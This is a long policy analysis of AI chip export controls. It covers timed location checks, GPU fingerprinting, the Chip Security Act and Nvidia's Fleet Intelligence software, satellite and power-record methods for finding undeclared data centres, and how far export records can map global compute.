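Suppose officials monitor a million chips and 2% are switched off on an ordinary day. Those 20,000 chips would not respond, and 1,000 stolen ones would barely change the total. Officials would learn more from which chips stop responding and when. If 1,000 chips sold to one recently founded company all stop responding in the same week, officials have good reason to call the company. For this reason, IAPS expects regulators to monitor groups of chips with the same buyer or shipper.

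Officials could reduce the uncertainty by requiring owners to announce planned shutdowns and to connect stored chips by a certain date. An owner who missed the date would have to explain why or let an inspector in. In the Megaspeed case, this would have let investigators rule out any of the roughly 50,000 uncatalogued GPUs that replied quickly to a server in Malaysia, and concentrate on the rest.

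Even a fast, valid reply doesn't show who is using the chip or for what purpose. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats location, user and use as separate things to verify.

### Fingerprints instead of keys

Manufacturing leaves tiny physical differences between chips of the same model. Researchers hope to use these differences as a fingerprint, so that a chip's identity doesn't depend only on a stored key that someone could copy. The manufacturer would measure each chip before selling it, and a verifier would later repeat the measurement and compare the results.

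El Español describes an experiment that used these physical variations and random numbers to generate unique identifiers for Nvidia H200s. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes using fingerprints instead of keys in timed location checks. The prototype recognised chips it had measured before with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests.

That result is encouraging, but a registry would have to distinguish millions of chips. If the method wrongly rejected one genuine chip in a thousand, checking a million chips daily would produce 1,000 false alarms a day. The fingerprint also has to stay recognisable as the chip heats up and ages, and a smuggler must not be able to record or simulate it, since a copied fingerprint would cause the same problem as a copied key.

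A different technique with the same name identifies the type of chip that trained a model. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* reports that the group UnemploymentLabs found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in the published weights of several Chinese models. Training starts from random numbers whose pattern depends partly on how many processing units the chip has. Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, while chips of the H100's generation have 132. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke export rules. The finding could still give investigators a reason to ask a developer where it got the chips.

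### Using the messages to choose inspections

CSET's preferred combination makes sense because each method covers some of the other's weaknesses. Suppose servers contact all 10,000 chips at a data centre every day, and all but 200 reply in time. An inspector can then examine 500 chips instead of 10,000, by looking for the 200 that didn't reply and checking a random 300 of the others for tampering or substitution. If 1% of the chips that seemed to reply were really somewhere else, the random sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

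The daily messages also help BIS decide where to send its few inspectors. A site where every chip has replied for months can wait longer for a visit than one where hundreds stopped replying last week. A data centre that keeps its chips off the internet sends no such messages, so inspectors would have to visit it more often and draw their sample from all of its chips.

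## Requiring location checks by law and by contract

Timed messages and inspections work only if chip owners cooperate, which smugglers won't do voluntarily. By early December 2026, Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would make location checks compulsory for AI chips sent abroad. Nvidia had also announced that foreign neoclouds must run its monitoring software. The law would cover more chips and companies than Nvidia's requirement, but Nvidia could act sooner.

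### What the bill would require

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) set out a detailed version of the bill on 28 June 2026. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican and the bill's sponsor in the House of Representatives, wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill. His text covers chips and servers in categories 3A090 and 4A090 and the related ".z" codes if the maker designed or marketed them for data centres. It excludes ordinary processors and the chips that direct network traffic.

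Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered product that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether the product has gone illegally to a country under a US arms embargo, or to any other country the department names. Despite the term, it need not be part of the chip. The text allows:

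- regular inspections or stocktakes at the approved site
- regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation the department considers reliable
- timed messages between the chip and a trusted server
- any other method that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

An American company that relies on its own statements must certify that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The department could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept a statement from Microsoft about a data centre in Malaysia but require timed messages from a new Malaysian neocloud.

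The bill's effect is hard to predict because it depends on what the department accepts as reliable. Yearly inspections might satisfy the law, and so might daily timed messages. But with yearly inspections, officials might not have noticed for eleven months that the 2,400 H100s had left Malaysia.

The department would have to study the options before choosing. It would owe Congress a report within 210 days, proposed regulations within 270 days and a final rule within a year. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, those deadlines would fall in late July, late September and late December 2027. The report would recommend methods and could propose looser export limits for countries whose chips use them. Two years after enactment, the department would begin annual studies of possible improvements. These would include the cost of defeating each method on a large scale, which matters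 because a smuggler has to fool the system for thousands of chips.

The final rule "may" require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in a permitted place, or when there is evidence of tampering. Companies would get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism first. But the department could also leave out this duty, and BIS would then depend on companies to voluntarily report problems involving their own customers.

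Another optional power, which matters more for compute governance, would let the department record the location and current end user of each covered product and require designers, manufacturers, sellers and distributors to supply that information. The record would be a registry of exported chips, though it might not include a cloud company's customers.

Nothing in the bill "may be construed to direct" the department to require a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The bill also may not be read as requiring physical changes to the hardware for location checks, or as applying to a factory such as TSMC that only makes chips others design. These limits don't ban kill switches, and the department keeps whatever other powers it has.

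The same clause excludes chips inside the United States. Prosecutors allege in several cases that smugglers bought chips at American addresses. Such a buyer would receive the chips without any required mechanism and would be very unlikely to add one before exporting them illegally. Chips already installed abroad also appear to fall outside the requirement until someone transfers them.

The department could waive the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its ordinary export powers hadn't dealt with competition from foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

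### From introduction to the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. Eight House members from both parties introduced their own version a week later, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill became milder over the next year. A July 2025 draft, published by the House Rules Committee, already allowed inspections and company certifications as well as timed messages.

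| | Versions of May 2025 | Version of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 180 days | One year, after a study |
| Method | Location verification for each chip | Inspections, company statements, timed messages or another reliable method |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory when a company has credible information | The department may require them |
| Disabling chips | Senate version ordered a study of ways to change how smuggled chips work | Not to be read as ordering a kill switch |

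The changes probably helped the bill win support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga credited technical help from the administration and comments from industry.

The Act made less progress through the defence bill. In 2025, Huizenga drafted an amendment to that year's bill, without success. In July 2026, *Tech* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that senators planned to include the Act in a package of amendments to the Senate's version of the new bill. But the Senate did not debate the bill that month, and BillTrack50 records that the motion to begin debate was withdrawn on 23 July. The House passed its own version without comparable chip restrictions,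 according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

The Megaspeed affair revived the effort in November. Lau and colleagues report that House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill. The administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and he agreed on 3 December.

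Eastland, citing people familiar with the talks, wrote that the Act and two other chip bills had undergone "minimal changes". Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. The June version is therefore a good guide to what Congress may pass, but details such as the optional reporting duty could still differ.

### What Fleet Intelligence does

Nvidia announced its monitoring software in December 2025 as an optional service for customers. It made the service, called Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026. In its post about the release, Nvidia presents the service mainly as a way to keep expensive chips running well and barely mentions smuggling.

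The customer installs a small program, or agent, on each server. The agent collects telemetry, such as temperature, power use, utilisation and errors, and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The customer can then view its chips by site and receive warnings about faults. The agent only reads data and can't change the server's settings. Nvidia has published the agent's code so that customers can see what it collects.

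The service also checks the chips, daily or on demand. The agent requests measurements of the chip's firmware, which the chip signs with a key that Nvidia can recognise. Nvidia's servers compare the measurements with the expected values and return a pass or a fail. A pass is good evidence that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, but on its own it does not show where the chip is.

The software estimates a chip's location from the delay of messages between the chip and Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, describes the accuracy as similar to looking up an internet address, which is usually enough to identify a country but often not a building. Nvidia's May post doesn't mention this feature. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country chips were in but wouldn't say whether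 it would work against smuggling.

The signed measurements are available only for Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but can't verify them this way, so an owner who controls the server might be able to give the agent false information about them. This is a serious gap for the chips already abroad, but probably not a permanent one, since other developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s.

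Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out, when Nvidia first described the software, that the service could do little about smuggling as long as it was voluntary. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared at a Senate hearing three days later. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) adds that Nvidia will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that its products are still there.

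Nvidia says the software already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Epoch AI estimated the world total at 20.2 million H100-equivalents, so 100,000 chips would be about 0.5% of it if they were all H100s and a little over 1% if they were all B200s. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then. The number of GPUs Nvidia monitors should grow quickly if the company enforces the new requirement, but it hasn't published a forecast.

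Nvidia also hasn't said when the requirement will start or how accurate its location estimates are. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that the company hasn't disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties. A threat to stop selling chips to any neocloud that disconnects its servers would be a powerful deterrent, but without consequences the requirement would mainly produce data about honest customers.

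### Security and feasibility

Some of the bill's critics worry that it would make chips easier to attack. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, writing about the 2025 text, noted that Nvidia sells the same chips to American and allied customers as to everyone else. An attacker who found a flaw in the location system might learn where the chips in military or other sensitive systems were, or disable them. The Center compared the proposal to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the chip the next year, and the government's plan to promote it collapsed.

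The June 2026 text meets much of this objection, because it doesn't order kill switches and must not be read as requiring anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's security. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a campaign page for the bill, argues that inspections would let secure data centres keep their chips off the internet, and that companies, not the government, would prove where the chips were. A timed exchange is also much less intrusive than Clipper, because it gives nobody access to the customer's data.

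If a manufacturer puts the same firmware on all its chips, a mistake in the location feature could still affect American customers, even though the law doesn't apply to them. A central record of chip locations would also still attract spies.

Critics have also doubted that the checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argued that tracking wasn't feasible at scale and that owners could disguise a chip's location by routing its messages through other computers. Such rerouting can falsify the location given by an internet address lookup, but it can't defeat a strict timed test.

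Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia representatives had privately said they could comply. In Infobae's retelling, they said in technical discussions that of course they could do it, but never put anything in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment and hasn't confirmed Foster's account. His account matters less now that Nvidia requires foreign neoclouds to use software it describes as a secure tool for verifying location and identity. Nvidia would find it hard to require such a tool and still maintain that location checks are infeasible. It is still reasonable to call the checks untested against a determined smuggler, because Nvidia has published no results from such a test.

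### Lost sales and the cost to honest firms

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expected location checks to make American chips less attractive abroad. The checks might slow the chips slightly or use more power, and foreign customers might not want American officials to know where their equipment was. Some could turn to Chinese suppliers. Supporters expect the checks to help exports. The Action Fund argues that BIS now has to choose between restricting sales broadly and tolerating smuggling, and that location checks would let it approve more exports.

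Both effects are plausible. Few customers could replace Nvidia with Huawei soon, because Huawei produces much less computing power, but governments planning data centres for the next decade may give more weight to their independence. More exports aren't guaranteed either, since the June text calls for the department's recommendations on relaxing the limits but doesn't require it to relax any. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), an analysis of the version the committee approved, the Congressional Budget Office expected BIS to deny more licences because of the bill.

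Hoefer also argued that law-abiding companies would pay for the system and deal with its false alarms while smugglers found ways around it. A reseller quoted by Martin had a similar worry about the November licence rule for Malaysia and its neighbours, which he said added another layer of compliance for honest, fully vetted customers. He was more positive about Fleet Intelligence, and said his company would gladly promise to install it if that helped customers get their chips approved.

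The Congressional Budget Office estimated that BIS would need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million over 2026–2031, and that the bill's mandate on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year. The second estimate covers only companies that don't need a licence and would have to give the department information. It leaves out most of what exporters might spend on the mechanisms themselves, because conditions attached to an export licence don't count as mandates under the budget rules.

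The ten employees would write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The budget estimate includes no new inspectors abroad. If the department relied heavily on site visits, companies would have to carry out and pay for most of them, or BIS would need more money. Timed messages would probably be cheaper than site visits.

Hoefer prefers better customer vetting, closer oversight of resellers and more monitoring of cloud companies. These would all help, but they are a poor substitute for location checks. In the Super Micro case, a customer allegedly passed vetting with false documents, which a check on the chips could have contradicted.

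### A legal duty compared with a sales contract

The practical difference between the bill and Nvidia's requirement lies in who controls the information and what happens when a customer refuses.

| | Chip Security Act, June 2026 version | Nvidia's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those exporting or transferring covered AI chips abroad, whoever designed them | Nvidia's neocloud customers outside the United States |
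| Who sees the data | Depends on the method; BIS may demand it and keep a record | Nvidia and the customer; BIS during inspections |
| If a customer refuses | A violation of export law | Nvidia has announced no penalty |
| Who can relax the rule | The Commerce Department, after notifying Congress | Nvidia |
| Who checks the seller | BIS, with reports to Congress | Nvidia's compliance staff and board |

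TechRadar describes Nvidia using the software to verify chips during BIS inspections. Under this arrangement, BIS doesn't appear to receive a continuous feed of locations. The software would help an inspector already at the site, but it would be less useful for choosing which sites to visit unless Nvidia also passed on its warnings to BIS. Huang announced a new chief compliance officer who will report to him and to the board. That may improve Nvidia's internal checks, but Nvidia would still be policing customers whose orders it wants.

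A contract also binds only those who sign it. A neocloud that objects to the software could buy chips from AMD, or buy second-hand Nvidia chips from an owner who never accepted the new terms. American neoclouds with data centres abroad are apparently exempt, as are foreign companies that use Nvidia's chips for their own work and don't rent them out. The law would apply equally to all of these companies when the chips crossed a border or changed hands within a foreign country.

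But a legal duty can be difficult to enforce abroad too. A shell company in Malaysia with no American assets may fear losing Nvidia's chips and support more than a fine from BIS. Nvidia can also act without waiting a year for regulations. The legal and contractual approaches could be combined. BIS could accept Fleet Intelligence as an approved mechanism, set standards for its accuracy and require Nvidia to report every chip that failed a check.

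### Licences to operate a chip

Neither the bill nor Fleet Intelligence would stop a diverted chip from working. Officials might learn that 1,000 H100s had disappeared from Malaysia, but the buyer in China could keep using them. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027. According to Infobae, the law would require licences to operate advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

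The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes one way this could work, from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. Each licence would allow a chip to do a limited amount of processing before its owner had to renew the licence. A smuggler who disconnected a chip to avoid location checks would eventually be unable to use it.

The security objection would also apply most strongly to such licences. If the licensing system failed or an attacker took it over, legitimate data centres could lose the use of their chips, just as smugglers would. Foreign governments would have to trust Washington to keep renewing the licences during a dispute. The system would also be only as secure as the part of the chip that checks the licence, and a Chinese buyer who had the hardware would have a strong reason to attack that part.

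## Finding large clusters that nobody declared

A government that suspects someone of running an undeclared cluster has no serial numbers or customer names to check, so location checks don't help and the government has to look for the building. A large cluster is hard to miss unless its owner tries to hide it. By Sastry and colleagues' figures, the 29,000 H100s needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 operations would draw about 36 megawatts. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the owner has to remove from the building.

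### What gives a data centre away

Epoch AI runs the main public search for AI data centres. Its searches usually begin with a lead from a news story, a company announcement, a social media post or another database. For example, after *The New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers looked through satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, they also found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

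From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or factory. Epoch AI distinguishes it by a combination of three features:

- cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof
- backup generators, usually diesel, in a row along the side
- a substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid (in China, often inside a building of its own).

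Documents contain details that the images lack. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Permit applications often include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. Grid operators and power suppliers know about large new connections, and MISO, which runs the grid in much of the American Midwest, has published some of them. Companies also disclose a good deal. Crusoe, the developer of a huge site in Abilene, Texas, described the site's power capacity and number of GPUs in a 2024 report.

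Satellite imaging doesn't require the other country's permission. Wasil and colleagues' *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) classes methods that need little or no access as "national technical means", separate from those that depend on a country's consent or on rules about hardware. Permits are less dependable abroad because outsiders can read them only if the local government publishes them.

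### Estimating the size of one site

The Abilene site shows how much this evidence can reveal. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the site at 824 megawatts of IT power (for the computing equipment alone) and 1.019 million H100-equivalents.

Satellite images of Abilene show rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each, which Epoch AI recognised as air-cooled chillers. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, it had worked out how a chiller's capacity depends on the number of fans. It then uses two formulas:

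IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the maximum power of the whole facility divided by that of its computing equipment. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else.

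Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power of each building at Abilene, some from its own models and some from reported capacity. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147. At that figure, eight buildings would need 1,176 megawatts. Dividing by 1.4 to convert total power to IT power gives 840 megawatts, close to the published 824.

A single document could have been badly misleading. Cleanview, a data company, found permits for gas turbines at Abilene with an initial capacity of 360 megawatts, less than a third of what the site needs. The site also takes power from the grid.

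The last step converts power into chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover the rest of the server and the equipment around it. For Nvidia's large GB200 servers, they multiply the power per chip by 1.74 in total. Epoch AI thinks Abilene has a mix of Nvidia B200s and B300s. If they were all B200s drawing 1,200 watts, each would need about 2,090 watts with overheads, and 824 megawatts would support roughly 395,000 of them. This version of the B200 does about two and a half times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so the total would be about a million H100-equivalents.

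Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Abilene, that would mean a range of about 590 to 1,150 megawatts, or 730,000 to 1.43 million H100-equivalents. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because Abilene has six estimates to compare and few other sites do. But the bottom of that range is 290,000 H100-equivalents below the central estimate, enough for ten clusters of 29,000. An outsider can tell that Abilene is enormous, but wouldn't notice if the owner moved 29,000 chips elsewhere.

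The cooling model has done well where Epoch AI could test it. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, while the water flow in a permit implies about 212. Elsewhere the model's results were between 77% and 118% of a reference value. Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit some of this data, though, so errors may be larger for unfamiliar equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

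Images are also poor at showing when chips start running. Epoch AI's page on the Abilene images estimated the site at 421 megawatts and 509,000 H100-equivalents for March 2026. In April, a post by Oracle implied that only 200 megawatts were running, and Epoch AI cut its estimate to two of the eight buildings running. Thermal images from drones can help show whether a building is in use, but someone has to fly the drone nearby.

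### How much of the world the survey covers

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 15% for Epoch AI's coverage is out of date. Epoch AI estimates that its survey covered 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The survey includes just under 100 sites with about 15 gigawatts of IT power in total. Epoch AI notes that at full capacity the sites would draw more electricity than New York City does at its peak.

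The other 54% is not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI prioritizes large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It also acknowledges missing many sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of computing power. A government that could demand records from electricity companies and builders would find many of these sites quickly.

Most of the sites are in the United States, where permits are relatively easy to find. But the fifth-largest by IT power is DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, at 473 megawatts, so the method also works in a country where BIS considers diversion especially likely. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a report from November 2026 on a Huawei data centre at Horinger in China.

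A site in the survey isn't necessarily one cluster. Epoch AI groups nearby buildings, usually less than 10 kilometres apart, into one site if they have the same hardware owner or operator, even if they aren't networked together. It often can't tell who uses a site.

### What happens as sites get smaller

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what an outsider would see at three sizes. They assume about one megawatt for every 1,000 H100s.

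| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building stands out. The chillers for 1,000 H100s could belong to a hospital or hotel, and a facility with 100 fits in a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from outside.

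Even some large sites are exceptions. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, which probably puts some of these buildings above 10,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

The best evidence for a limit near 10 megawatts comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

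Four sites are too few to establish a limit. A program that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites it found. If there were 20, a program that misses 14% of such sites would still find them all about 5% of the time. They acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one analysis, and that more effort might reveal smaller sites.

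A search program also has to avoid false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 industrial buildings, analysts would have 1,000 sites to rule out by other means.

The detection limit depends on power and heat, so each new generation of chips lets an owner fit more computing power beneath it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Nebraska site has 199,000 H100-equivalents at 237 megawatts of IT power, and projects 904,000 at 395 megawatts in late 2028. At the 2028 efficiency, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only 4.4 megawatts, and a 10-megawatt site could hold about 23,000. So even if satellite searches stay equally good at finding a 10-megawatt site, they will miss larger clusters than they do now, while better algorithms make smaller clusters matter more.

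Nobody has a reliable current count of the buildings such a search would have to consider. Pilz and Heim's estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts dates from 2023, before much of the recent construction. A newer database, described in Princeton University's *451 Research Data Center Knowledge Base*, lists more than 13,000 facilities in 130 countries up to early 2026. It includes cryptocurrency sites and data centres of all sizes, so it doesn't replace the older estimate of large ones.

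### Why electricity use is not enough

Most commercial buildings use much more electricity during the day than at night, while a data centre's demand stays high and fairly steady. An electricity company could search its records for customers with this pattern.

However, many other electricity customers have the same pattern of use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. That is an average of 75 megawatts per site, enough to power about 75,000 H100s. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories and ordinary data centres also run day and night. At one megawatt, the candidates include large hospitals, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges, and at 0.1 megawatts there are millions of similar customers in the United States alone.

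Searching by heat has the same weakness. Scher and Thiergart suggest using infrared satellites to look for buildings that stay in a narrow temperature range all day, as a data centre may because its chips and cooling run constantly. They expect this to help find data centres in use, but doubt that satellites can tell AI data centres from others.

Getting power records also requires the electricity company's cooperation, which a hostile government could forbid. The records won't show a site that generates all its own electricity, and some American developers already build their own power plants for ordinary commercial reasons. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore see power data mainly as a supplement to images. For example, a building that looks like a warehouse in images but uses 30 megawatts around the clock deserves a closer look.

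### When the owner is trying to hide

All these limits assume that nobody is deliberately hiding the site. An owner willing to spend more and build more slowly can suppress some of the usual signs, which increases the size of the smallest site that outsiders can reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

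A cluster of 29,000 H100s falls well within that range. A government therefore can't rely on satellite images alone to rule out that its rival has a secret cluster capable of a frontier training run. The number of chips with no known owner, around a million, gives only a loose upper limit on the size of such a cluster.

This conclusion is tentative because Koopmanschap and Barten call deliberate concealment under-investigated, and intelligence agencies may have abilities they don't publish. Sensors that pick up vibrations from fans and compressors could help with underground sites, for example. But someone has to place them nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

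Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are also cautious about searching from outside. They describe six largely independent approaches to verification: security features in the chips, devices that monitor network traffic, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They treat satellite images and public information only as supplements, because a determined government could evade both.

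But evading one detection method can expose the owner to another. Baker and colleagues give the example of a government that puts a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites. The government might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such projects, whose employees could report the project or talk to a foreign intelligence agency. More ordinary hiding places would also tend to cost more and involve more people.

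A secret AI project would currently involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. These figures exclude most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. As with smuggling, a reward might persuade one of them to report the project. However, a government could restrict the work to a small, closely watched group, and Baker and colleagues expect the number of people needed to fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

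Nuclear arms control combined methods in a similar way. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, Baker describes treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, declared the number, types and locations of their weapons. Each then checked the other's declaration with satellites and on-site inspections. For AI, inspectors could likewise use a satellite image or a tip to decide which building to ask to see.

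### How much a second method adds

The benefit of combining methods depends on whether they miss the same sites. Suppose there are 100 hidden clusters, and satellite images and human sources each miss 30 of them. The share that escapes both is:

Missed by both = share missed by images × share of those that human sources also miss

If the methods are independent, human sources miss 30% of the 30 clusters that images missed, or nine. Together the two methods find 91.

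Now suppose that human sources miss two-thirds of the clusters that images missed. Each method still misses 30 overall, but both miss the same 20, so together they find only 80. This could easily happen, because a small site has less visible equipment and employs fewer people who might talk.

| How the misses overlap | Missed by both | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding from one method exposes the site to the other | 5 (for example) | 95 |
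| Independent | 9 | 91 |
| Correlated | 20 | 80 |
| Both methods miss the same sites | 30 | 70 |

Epoch AI's methods are correlated, since its researchers often search satellite images only after learning where to look from a news story or document. Both methods might miss a site that never made the news. Searching a whole region without leads would be more independent, but also much more work.

Correlation can make inspectors overconfident as well, because they don't know how many hidden clusters there are. Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and they estimate the total from the overlap between two catches:

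Estimated total = number found by the first method × number found by the second ÷ number found by both

In the independent case, each method finds 70 clusters, with 49 in common. The formula gives 70 × 70 ÷ 49, or 100, so inspectors who had found 91 would correctly conclude that about nine were left. In the correlated case, the methods have 60 clusters in common and the formula gives about 82. Inspectors who had found 80 would think they had missed about two, when they had missed 20.

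Governments could measure some of this correlation by testing each method on data centres they already know about, without telling the searchers where to look. The results would probably be too optimistic, though, because the owners of those data centres weren't trying to hide them.

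## How far export-control records can serve AI governance

Any government that wanted to limit frontier training, or just monitor it, would need to know who in the world could use 100,000 H100-equivalents for a single job on a given day. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, that many chips finish a run of 10^26 operations in about a month. To identify who has that capacity, an official needs to know the number, location, owner and current user of the chips at each site.

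Four sites show how much of this the existing records supply. Oracle's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and Huawei's at Horinger in Inner Mongolia are real. The other two are hypothetical sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents each, one run by a French cloud company in France and the other by a Malaysian neocloud in Johor.

### Four sites, five kinds of record

| Record | Abilene, Texas | French company in France | Malaysian company in Johor | Horinger, China |
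|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences | None | Usually none | Only for chips supplied since November 2026 | None |
| Sellers' monthly reports to BIS | None | None | None, because they cover American-owned sites | None |
| Checks on customers | No duty under export rules | Suppliers must ask about Chinese customers | Suppliers must ask about Chinese customers | None |
| Location software | Optional | Nvidia says it will require it | Nvidia says it will require it | None |
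| Public estimates | About 1 million H100-equivalents; Oracle owns them, OpenAI uses them | Patchy | Power of the largest sites, less on owners and users | About 81,000 H100-equivalents; Huawei owns them |

BIS has no licence file for the Abilene site, the largest of the four, because nobody exported the chips. Nvidia and Oracle have exact figures, and an American investigator could demand them in a particular case, but no export rule requires the companies to report them. An American official who wanted a quick answer would therefore turn to the public estimates, which suggest that the site could do ten jobs of this size at once. French and British officials can read the same estimates, so the American starts with almost no advantage on this site.

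The US government's records on the French site are nearly as thin. A French company buying chips for use in France generally needs no licence, and if a Taiwanese manufacturer shipped the servers directly, no American export declaration exists either. BIS might hear of the site if the site rented more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies. Nvidia would know more once its monitoring requirement starts. The French official has a better source in the annual reports that EU energy rules require from most data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power. A site with 100,000 H100s would need about 200 times that much. The reports give each data centre's owner, location, power and energy use, but they don't count AI chips, and a British official can see only the totals that the EU publishes. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which compiled its own database of sites above 10 megawatts,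 notes that no complete public list of European AI data centres exists.

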